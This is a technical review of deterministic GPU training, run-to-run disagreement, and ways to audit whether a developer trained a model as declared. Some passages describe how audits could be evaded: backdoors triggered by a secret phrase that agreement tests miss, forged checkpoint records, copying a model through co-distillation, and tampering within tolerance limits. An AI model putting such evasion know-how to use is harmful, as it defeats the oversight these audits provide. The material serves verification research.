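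*DASH* reduces the waiting by staggering the work. With four processors and four pieces of text, the first processor takes the pieces in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the second takes them in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on, so no two processors need to add to the same gradient at once. Schedules of this kind made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode.

*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) describes a way to get the same total whatever order the contributions are added in. The program first calculates a limit on how large the total can be, uses it to choose a step size, and rounds each contribution to a whole number of steps. Computers add whole numbers exactly, so the order doesn't affect the total. For example, with a step of 1/8, contributions of 1.37, 2.52 and −0.81 round to 11, 20 and −6 steps, which add up to 25 steps, or 3.125. The exact sum is 3.08,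 but the real program uses far finer steps, so its rounding error is smaller.

Achanta trained a language model three times for 2,000 steps with deterministic kernels and got bit-identical weights. The loss on held-out text was 3.946, within the range of 3.939 to 3.951 obtained with other kernels, so determinism had no visible effect on the model's quality.

### Making reinforcement learning repeatable

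On-policy reinforcement learning can repeat exactly only if the model generates the same text each time. Inference software processes prompts in batches and chooses its kernels partly by batch size, so the other prompts in a batch can change the rounding and therefore the answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used inference program. The mode uses kernels from Thinking Machines Lab that give the same result for every batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the idea to systems that split each layer among different numbers of GPUs.

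Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels already give the same bits whatever else is in the batch, and that the differences come from switching between kernels. Their system fixes the few values that control which kernel is used. They generated 512 answers with each of three models, and every answer stayed bit-for-bit identical when they changed the rest of the batch. The guarantee holds only within one hardware and software configuration.

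The training program must also assign each token the same probability as the text generator does. With ordinary software, the two probabilities matched bit for bit on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens, compared with all tokens with Detent. In another test, an ordinary run collapsed and its reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436, while the Detent run reached 0.843. Removing numerical differences may therefore help a model learn, but with only one run of each kind, we can't tell how often it would help.

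Several reinforcement learning packages now offer deterministic training. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide by Hu, Huang and colleagues last updated in June 2026, describes the settings for the verl package. These settings make PyTorch use deterministic operations, give each request its own seed, and fix the order in which requests run. If a second model scores the answers, it must handle them one at a time. The documented settings for slime and vime, two similar packages, also fix the route by which GPUs combine their sums.

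verl's guarantee does not cover models that use external tools over several turns. The tools take a different amount of time in each run, so requests reach the text generator in a different order. Hu and colleagues recommend the deterministic mode for debugging, testing and research, but not for production training.

### What determinism costs

Older measurements of the cost vary enormously. In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues reported overheads of up to 746%, 241% and 196% on three GPU architectures. Summers and Dinneen put the cost of switching off cuDNN's nondeterminism at about 15%. The figures for 2026 depend mainly on which part of the work has to be deterministic:

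| Work | Deterministic method | Compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, backward pass | FlashAttention-3's own mode | up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| Attention, backward pass | FoldAttention | about 5% faster on eight typical model shapes |
| Whole training step, 1 billion weights | FoldAttention | within 0.5% |
| Generating text | Built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token |
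| Generating text | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |
| Whole reinforcement learning step | Detent | up to 1.18 times as long |
| Whole reinforcement learning run | verl | 10–30% lower throughput, without a scoring model |

The built-in modes appear to add less overhead in some other tests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first kernels and about 34% after their integration into SGLang. Large developers also use such methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its language model, describes deterministic kernels for pretraining, post-training and inference, and calls their overhead minimal.

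For ordinary training on one type of GPU, the overhead of removing numerical noise is therefore no longer a strong reason to accept it. The overhead is still noticeable in reinforcement learning, and numerical noise during tool use remains an unsolved problem in verl.

### Why removing part of the noise may achieve little

In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, cuDNN's rounding alone caused almost as much churn as all sources of noise combined, so removing every other source would barely have reduced churn. Once one discrepancy has grown enough to lead two runs to different models, other discrepancies add little churn.

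Bhojanapalli and colleagues' GPU runs are a partial exception, since fixing the seeds roughly halved churn, to 3.7%. Removing some of the noise can therefore help when the rest does not grow as far, but only removing all of it brought churn to zero.

Some numerical noise can easily remain after an attempt to remove it all. With verl's settings, training continues with only a warning when an operation has no deterministic version. The same seed may also produce different random numbers on different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues found that one seed produced the same numbers on five types of GPU for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 an older GPU produced different ones.

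Training is also just as sensitive to numerical noise when the software is deterministic. Determinism only ensures that rerunning the same configuration produces the same model. In the micro-batch experiment by Feng and colleagues, each configuration was repeatable, but different configurations still led to very different models.

### Averaging several models

Other methods try to make training less sensitive to small differences between runs. Most trials of these methods varied the seeds as well as the rounding, so we can only infer how well they work when runs differ in numerical noise alone.

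The simplest remedy is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Summers and Dinneen compared pairs of ensembles on CIFAR-10, with all sources of noise active:

| Models in each ensemble | Churn between ensembles | 10.7% divided by √N | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.26 points |
| 2 | 6.9% | 7.6% | 0.19 points |
| 5 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 0.12 points |
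| 10 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.11 points |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.11 points |

The third column shows the churn expected from a simple argument. Averaging $N$ independent predictions shrinks their random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. The label can change only on inputs where the top two classes are close enough for the remaining variation to swap them. If such near-ties are evenly spread, their number shrinks by the same factor. Churn fell slightly faster than this, but halving it takes three or four times as much training.

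Ensembles are also more accurate than single models, which reduces churn because there are fewer mistakes on which runs can differ. Averaging four models cut the error rate by about a quarter, from 10% to about 7.3%, but cut churn by more than half, so greater accuracy can't easily explain the whole effect. Greater confidence can't explain it either if the ensemble averages probabilities, because its top probability is never higher than the average of its members' top probabilities.

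Summers and Dinneen also tested two methods that need only one training run. A snapshot ensemble raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles, saves the model at the end of each cycle, and averages the saved models' predictions. Test-time augmentation averages one model's predictions for altered copies of the same image, here up to 162 flipped and shifted versions. Snapshots alone reduced churn from 10.7% to 6.1%, augmentation alone to 6.9%, and the two together to 4.6%. Both methods require more computation per prediction.

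These methods also raised accuracy, so Summers and Dinneen compared networks of different sizes. A 10-layer ResNet with both methods was 88.7% accurate and had 6.7% churn. An ordinary 14-layer ResNet was more accurate, at 89.8%, but had 10.7% churn.

On ImageNet, the combination reduced churn from 20.7% to 13.1%, while the variation in accuracy stayed at about 0.1 points. Snapshots made almost no difference on MNIST. They reduced churn in a small language model from 17.4% to 13.7%, but made its average predictions slightly worse.

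None of the optimisers, gradient size limits, or training lengths tested (50 to 2,000 epochs) made runs more alike without harming performance. Widening the network reduced churn from 40.8% at an eighth of the normal width to 3.8% at eight times the normal width. But at the largest width, a one-bit change still caused as much churn as all the sources of noise together. Summers and Dinneen could not tell whether the reduction came from width itself or from better accuracy.

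### Confidence and co-distillation

The margin condition described earlier suggests that churn should fall if models become more confident or their probabilities move closer together, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried both approaches.

To raise confidence, they added a penalty on entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. To bring probabilities together, they used co-distillation, which trains two models $w_1$ and $w_2$ at once and penalises differences between their outputs:

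$$L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\Vert\,p'_i) + \mathrm{KL}(p'_i\,\Vert\,p_i)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss, $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the two models' probabilities for training example $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer keeps one of the two models. The churn figures compare models from separate pairs, so neither model influenced the other.

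| Dataset | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty | Co-distillation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% (94.0%) | 5.6% (94.1%) | 4.3% (94.6%) | 4.2% (94.6%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8% (73.3%) | 26.6% (73.2%) | 17.7% (76.6%) | 17.1% (76.5%) |
| ImageNet | 15.2% (76.0%) | 14.9% (76.4%) | 11.5% (76.7%) | 11.1% (76.6%) |
| iNaturalist | 27.0% (61.0%) | 25.8% (62.7%) | 21.7% (61.6%) | 21.0% (61.1%) |
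| SVHN | 14.3% (87.2%) | 14.1% (87.2%) | 8.5% (89.6%) | 7.8% (89.2%) |

Each cell gives churn, with accuracy in brackets. The researchers chose the penalty strengths that gave the lowest churn, so the figures may make the methods look slightly better than they are.

Raising confidence alone did very little to reduce disagreement, because two models can become more confident while still favoring different classes. For example, if one model gives two classes probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and the other gives them (0.4, 0.6), squaring each probability and rescaling gives about (0.69, 0.31) and (0.31, 0.69). The models still disagree, and their probabilities are further apart. The entropy penalty also made the probabilities less reliable. On ImageNet, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points.

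Co-distillation worked better even though it made the models less confident, so confidence can't explain its advantage. Accuracy often rose as well, but on iNaturalist the combined method cut churn by 22% with almost no change in accuracy. One possible reason is that each model learns from its partner's predictions as well as from the labels, and so comes to resemble a small ensemble. Training takes twice as much compute, but each prediction takes no more than before.

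### Smooth activations

Another approach changes the network's hidden units. The units described earlier, called ReLUs, have a slope that jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones, so a tiny change in a unit's input can switch its gradient on or off.

Shamir and colleagues, in *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020), identify this kink as a major cause of differences between runs. They propose SmeLU, which replaces it with a short curve:

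$$\mathrm{SmeLU}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -\beta \\ (x+\beta)^2/(4\beta) & -\beta < x < \beta \\ x & x \ge \beta. \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the width of the curve. When the input changes from −0.0001 to 0.0001, a ReLU's slope changes from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, SmeLU's slope changes only from 0.4999 to 0.5001.

Shamir and colleagues found that smooth units gave a better trade-off between accuracy and reproducibility than ReLUs. Greater accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain in reproducibility, although this comparison does not rule out an effect of confidence. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) reports that the benefit disappears if the initial weights differ greatly or the data order varies too much. Reruns with the same seed have the same initial weights and data order, so smooth units may suit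 them particularly well.

### Anchoring a model to its starting point

Feng and colleagues tried to stabilise how often models admit failure during reinforcement learning. They added a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from, and applied it only to failed attempts in the required format. For each token $t$ of those attempts, let $r_t$ be the logarithm of its probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current one. The penalty is

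$$\frac{0.04}{32\times1024}\sum_t\left(e^{r_t} - r_t - 1\right).$$

Each term is zero if the two models give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the current model has halved the token's probability, the term is about 0.31.

| Model | Pairs of runs | Standard deviation of admissions, without penalty | With penalty | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 20 | 18.9 points | 8.9 points | −6.0 points |
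| 7 billion weights | 19 | 28.1 points | 9.0 points | +6.9 points |

The smaller model became more consistent while solving fewer problems, so better performance can't explain the gain in consistency. Slower learning explains part of it. Feng and colleagues compared the penalised runs with ordinary runs at an earlier step, when the solve rates were similar. The ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, and that of the penalised runs was still 36% lower.

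The spread between runs can also shrink because a behaviour has become almost universal or very rare. In the three ordinary runs that continued to step 600, the standard deviation fell from 27.3 to 2.3 points as admissions nearly disappeared. In the penalised runs, by contrast, the smaller model's average admission rate hardly changed, at 68% compared with 63%. The larger model's rate rose from 32% to 80%, but its runs were still more consistent after a statistical adjustment for the higher average.

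Penalising drift only in the failed reasoning worked about as well as the full penalty and reduced the number of solved problems by about as much. Penalising only the text after the attempt had no detectable effect, but that text was only 4% of the tokens. The part of the answer that keeps admissions stable therefore overlaps with the part where the model learns to solve problems, which may be why the smaller model performed worse.

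### Why agreement does not prove how a model was trained

If training runs that differ only in numerical noise agree more closely, a verifier can set a tighter tolerance. But a model within that tolerance may still have been trained differently than its developer claims.

Very stable training can even hide that history. A linear classifier's predictions, for example, reveal almost nothing about which initial weights the developer used.

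A developer can also train a model directly to agree with another, as co-distillation does by penalizing differences between their outputs. A dishonest developer could use a similar penalty to copy an honestly trained model without carrying out the declared training.

Churn measures disagreement only on the test inputs. If a developer alters a model to misbehave when given a secret phrase, and no test prompt contains that phrase, the altered model can agree with an unaltered one on all of them.

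## Which comparison a verifier of training should use

A verifier may want to check three separate claims about a model:

- The developer ran the training it described. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, use the term "computational integrity" for the assurance that a computer really ran the program its operator claims.
- The deployed model is the one that the developer trained, or the one that an auditor examined.
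- Another training run would produce a model that behaves the same way.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a developer could train exactly as declared and then deploy a different model. The right comparison therefore depends on the claim:

| Comparison | The developer ran the stated training | The deployed model is the right one | Another run would behave the same way |
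|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate metrics | Weak, since very different runs score alike | Weak, for the same reason | Useful only for the average they measure |
| Output agreement | Weak if honest reruns disagree as much as dishonest ones | Useful when the weights are secret | Best, given several reruns |
| Weight distance | Informative over short stretches, but forgeable | Useful when the developer has altered the model since | Poor |
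| Bit-exact equality | Strong, if the arithmetic is repeatable | Strong, if the file is unchanged | Shows only that one configuration repeats |

### Checking that two models are the same

This check requires no retraining. Copying a file involves no rounding, so a verifier can hash the deployed weights and compare the result with a hash from the end of training or from the audit. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) needed only about 15 seconds on an Apple computer to hash the weights and optimiser state of a language model with eight billion weights.

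A hash also changes if the developer makes a harmless alteration, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. The verifier can then apply the same conversion to the audited weights and hash the result. Weight distance helps when the developer has trained the model further, because a small distance suggests a common origin. A large distance is only weak evidence against one, since reordering a network's hidden units can increase the distance without changing any output.

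If the verifier can only send prompts to the model, output agreement is the main option left. Chang and colleagues found that refusal rates can identify a model's pretraining run, but these rates can't rule out a later change to the model.

### Checking that another run would behave the same way

Bit-exact reproduction does little to show that a result would hold under other configurations. An auditor who repeats only the developer's configuration sees none of the variation that Feng and colleagues found when they changed the micro-batch size. A developer could also try many configurations, keep the one with the best result, and reproduce that result exactly on request.

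A better test is to train several times while varying the numerical noise, for instance by changing the micro-batch size or GPU type, and to compare the models' outputs on the behaviours that matter. Comparing average accuracy is enough only if the claim is about average accuracy.

Showing that a behaviour is stable takes many reruns. Suppose a developer claims that at least 95% of reruns would produce a model that refuses a certain kind of dangerous request. If the true share were just under 95%, the chance that 59 reruns would all refuse is about $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. A verifier who wants 95% confidence therefore needs 59 reruns that all refuse. Chang and colleagues' one-billion-weight model took about four days to pretrain on eight GPUs, so 59 reruns would take almost eight months on the same machine. For larger models, a verifier can do only a few reruns, which may reveal that a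 behaviour is unstable but can't show that it is stable.

### The limits of a churn threshold

To check that a developer ran the stated training, an auditor might retrain the model and accept the developer's version if churn between the two is low enough. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 results show the problem. Suppose an honest rerun gives churn of 10.6%, the figure for a one-bit change, and a run with a different seed gives 10.7%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error of the measured churn is

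$$\sqrt{\frac{0.106 \times 0.894}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0031,$$

or 0.31 percentage points, which is three times the difference the auditor is looking for. A threshold of 11.1% would accept 95% of honest reruns, but it would also accept about 91% of runs with the wrong seed.

To accept 95% of honest reruns and reject 95% of the others, the auditor would need about a million test images. Even a million is enough only if every pair of honest runs has the same underlying churn. In practice some pairs will differ more than others, and adding images doesn't reduce that variation.

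Using the wrong seed may be harmless, but the threshold would probably miss more serious changes too. As *OPEN-1B* points out, a few training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If changing one bit of one weight causes almost as much churn as a new seed, adding those examples might not cause noticeably more.

### Comparing weights over short stretches

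Runs that start from the same weights drift apart gradually, so an auditor can learn more by comparing them early.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, relies on such short comparisons. The developer saves checkpoints of the weights during training. The auditor starts from some of these checkpoints, repeats the training up to the next one, and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Forged records can pass tolerance-based weight checks of this kind, as Srivastava and colleagues report.

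### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor with a different type of GPU to get exactly the same weights as the developer, which would remove the need for a tolerance. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer trains in 64-bit arithmetic, although the client wants 32-bit weights.
2. After each layer's calculation, in both the forward and backward passes, the program rounds the result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so this removes nearly all of them.
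3. The program records the direction of rounding wherever another GPU might have rounded the other way.
4. At regular intervals, the developer hashes the weights.
5. The auditor repeats the training, follows the recorded rounding directions, and compares hashes.

The record in step 3 is necessary because rounding sometimes enlarges a difference. Suppose the program rounds to two decimal places. If the developer's GPU computes 1.2349999 and the auditor's computes 1.2350001, the results round to 1.23 and 1.24. The auditor follows the record and rounds down, so both continue with 1.23.

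Copying the recorded rounding direction for every value would cause new errors. If the developer's GPU computes 1.2300001 and the auditor's computes 1.2299999, both round to 1.23, the first down and the second up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 1.22. The program therefore records a direction only for values far enough from the nearest rounded number, and marks all others "ignore".

The developer combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash is computed from two hashes in the layer below, up to a single hash at the top. If the auditor's top hash matches the developer's, all the checkpoints match. If it doesn't, the two parties work down the tree to find the last checkpoint on which they agree and the first on which they differ. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between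 those two checkpoints.

The researchers tested the method on two models:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Training | from random weights on CIFAR-10 | fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Corrections per step, forward pass | 15 | 2 |
| Corrections per step, backward pass | 10 | 19 |
| Time per step without the method | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time per step for the developer | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
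| Time per step for the auditor | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Compressed record per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The weights matched exactly for every pairing of an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. The developer's training time rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by 1.3 to 1.7. The researchers describe the baseline only as training without rounding or disk access. If that baseline already used 64-bit arithmetic, these factors leave out the time added by switching from 32-bit.

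Storage is the main drawback. A ResNet-50 step produces about 456 million entries, and all of them must be stored because nobody knows beforehand which 25 or so the auditor will need. Each entry has three possible values, so five fit in one byte ($3^5 = 243$, which is under 256). Training for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 takes about 78,000 steps, and the entries would fill roughly 7.5 terabytes even after further compression. For GPT-2, however, proof-of-learning would need about 140 times as much storage as this method if it saved the weights at every step.

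Coarser rounding could make the record unnecessary. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded to 27 bits instead of 32, the auditor needed no corrections in either task, although training took longer. But a value can still fall on a rounding boundary, and one mismatch changes every later hash. Arun and colleagues similarly object that GPU differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits of 64-bit arithmetic.

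### How much a false record could change

A dishonest developer might record rounding directions that lead to a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the developer little room, because it must still use the agreed data and settings. In an appendix, they compare how far models diverge when only the GPU type changes and when the order of the data changes. The figures are averages over ten pairs of models:

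| What differed | Weight distance | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Data order | 133.2 | 5.3 |

Changing the data order moved the weights about 120 times as far as GPU noise did, and the outputs about 20 times as far. The researchers reason that a client who would accept any data order is unlikely to object to a model that differs only in rounding.

These results are hard to reconcile with Summers and Dinneen's experiments, in which rounding noise and data order produced almost the same churn. The type of training may explain the difference. The appendix doesn't name the model, but if it was GPT-2, the training was a short fine-tuning run, and other researchers have also found that small changes grow little in fine-tuning. If it was the ResNet-50 trained from random weights, the conflict would be much stronger. Churn and distance between outputs are also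 different measures.

The table also describes honest runs, while a dishonest developer would choose its rounding directions on purpose. At 25 corrections per step, a full ResNet-50 run contains nearly two million places where the direction matters, so the developer could reach an enormous number of models. In practice, its search is limited because it would have to train each candidate to find out how it behaves. Srivastava and colleagues leave the effect of deliberately false records to future work.

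### Fixing the order of every operation

Arun and colleagues avoid the need for a record by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so their software, RepOps, calculates different entries in parallel but always adds the terms of each entry in sequence.

The accompanying system, Verde, is for a client who gives the same training job to at least two companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they disagree, then the first operation in that step where they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client gets the right answer if at least one company is honest. For a model with eight billion weights, saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 cuts the share of training that must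 be repeated in a dispute from under 6% to about 1%, but increases storage from hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes.

How much RepOps slows training depends heavily on the hardware. Training a language model with one billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with ordinary software on an A100 GPU, and 374% longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights took 126% longer. Arun and colleagues argue that fixed ordering has the advantage of working at low precision, but the version they tested supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

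*OPEN-1B*, from the same company, Gensyn, removes both limits. The company pretrained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs in about a month. It fixed the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients, as well as the order of addition within each GPU, and made the order of the training data independent of the number of GPUs. The software computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so every device draws the same ones. It also sets extremely small numbers to zero on every device, because Apple's GPUs do so by default.

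An auditor can replay any step on one ordinary computer by doing each GPU's share of the work in turn. Replaying the whole run this way would take far too long, so the developers propose that many volunteers each check different steps. Reproducible training runs at 217,000 tokens per second, about a fifth of the 1,136,000 that optimised PyTorch reaches on the same machines. Hashing the model's full state at every step lowers the speed to 169,000. The comparison with PyTorch understates how much reproducibility slows training, because the reproducible version used faster 8-bit arithmetic and the PyTorch version used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, the reproducible version was almost nine times slower.

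### Reproducing the GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, leaves the developer's software unchanged and puts all the extra work on the auditor. The researchers ran small test calculations to work out how NVIDIA's matrix circuits add and round. When multiplying small blocks of 16-bit numbers, for example, the A100 adds the running total to the first eight products and then adds the other eight. The H100 adds all 16 products at once and keeps one more bit of precision.

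A CPU program that imitates these steps matched the GPUs' results bit for bit in 100,000 random tests, but it is very slow. It takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, whereas an H100 at its peak speed of about a thousand trillion operations per second would take around 0.14 milliseconds. The matrix multiplications in a single step of *OPEN-1B*'s training would take such a CPU about six months, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

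The method is therefore practical only for checking small pieces of a computation. Badash and colleagues have not yet used it with a complete model, and they leave attention, convolution and other manufacturers' chips to future work. The method also can't recover an order of addition that depended on which GPU core finished first, so the developer's software must still be deterministic.

### Replaying a sample of steps

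An auditor with the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer can use a simpler test and require an exact match. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking companies that fine-tune language models for clients. The company records a hash for every training step and saves its full state at intervals, including the optimiser's averages, the random number generator's state and the position in the data. It must commit to these records before the auditor picks steps at random. For each chosen step, the auditor restores the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays training up to that step, and checks for an exact match.

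In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, replay reproduced all 2,100 steps bit for bit. The deterministic settings and record-keeping slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, with the larger slowdown on longer texts.

Xia and colleagues also planted two false reports and a skipped update in a 100-step run. An audit of ten random steps found one of the false reports and rejected the run. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. It stopped before it reached the skipped update, which a separate check caught.

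Sampling leaves gaps. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor picks $s$ at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s}\bigg/\binom{N}{s}.$$

An auditor who picks ten of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of picking at least one false step if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. Replaying the steps that lead up to each pick improves these odds somewhat. Still, if only one step is false, the auditor has to pick 180 of the 200 to have a 90% chance of picking it.

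An auditor can also focus on steps whose reported loss or weight change looks unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the company had raised the learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the company had skipped updates. The researchers used their knowledge of the false steps to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

### A tolerance for each operation

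*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) allows small differences instead of trying to remove them, and sets a separate limit on them for each operation in a network. When two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to one operation whose inputs they agree on, so differences from earlier operations don't affect the decision.

They use two kinds of limit. One comes from the mathematics of rounding. If a computer adds $n$ numbers $x_i$ and gets $\hat{s}$ instead of the exact sum $s$, then

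$$|\hat{s} - s| \;\le\; \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|,$$

where $u = 2^{-24}$ is the largest relative error from one rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. For 4,096 numbers, the error can be at most 0.00024 times the sum of their absolute values. This worst case requires nearly every rounding to err in the same direction. If rounding errors are independent and average zero, a limit 16 times smaller holds with a probability of at least 99.9%.

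The other kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much every operation's results differed, and tripled the largest differences to set the limits. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

The researchers then tried to change models' answers by tampering with intermediate results while staying within the limits. Under the measured limits, none of the 1,250 attempts per model succeeded, and 1,000 honest runs per model raised no false alarms. Up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on a language model with eight billion weights under the smaller theoretical limit, and up to 59% succeeded on BERT under the worst-case limit.

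All of these tests involved running finished models. Yao and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to training if the parties first found the disputed step and then the disputed operation, but they did not try it.

### Tolerance or exactness

The designs differ widely in cost and in the hardware they allow:

| Design | Largest test | Auditor's hardware | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
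| Srivastava and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 117 million weights | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2–1.4 times as long, plus storage |
| Verde | Fine-tuning, 8 billion weights | One GPU with standard 32-bit arithmetic | 2.3 times as long |
| *OPEN-1B* | Pretraining, 1.6 billion weights | NVIDIA or Apple GPU, or CPU | about 5 times as long |
| Hawkeye | Single matrix multiplications | CPU | none beyond deterministic software |
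| REPLAYAUDIT | Fine-tuning, 14 billion weights | Same GPU type and software | 1.1–1.5 times as long (7 billion weights) |
| TAO | Running a model, 8 billion weights | Any GPU type with measured limits | 1.003 times as long |

The case for tolerance is mostly practical, since developers can keep their fast software and the auditor can use different hardware. Yao and colleagues also argue that networks are robust to small rounding differences, so demanding identical bits rejects results that are correct for practical purposes. However, a new GPU or software version may produce differences between honest runs that exceed the old limits, and someone then has to measure the limits again. When two possible words are nearly tied, a permitted difference can also change the text, so the parties must agree beforehand on a rule for breaking ties.

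Robustness to rounding is a much safer assumption for a finished model than for one in training. A pass through a finished model involves a few thousand operations, and Yao and colleagues found that differences between GPUs did not build up across them. Training repeats such passes for thousands of steps and can greatly amplify a small difference. A developer that stayed within the allowed tolerance at every step might therefore still influence the final model. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances because permitted deviations could add up to an unnoticed change. No one has measured how precisely a developer could steer training this way.

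Exact replay leaves no such room in the steps an auditor checks, so it is the better test of whether a developer ran the stated training. A passed audit shows that the checked steps match the record, but not that the unchecked steps do or that the declared data were harmless. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because an unnoticed software update could cause one.

The choice then depends largely on the auditor's hardware. If the auditor has the same type of GPU and software as the developer, sampled replay is practical today. With different hardware, the developer must either accept much slower training or store large records. Verde and Hawkeye together suggest a method with less overhead, in which the parties narrow a dispute to one matrix multiplication and a CPU reproduces the developer's GPU result exactly. Nobody appears to have built such a system.
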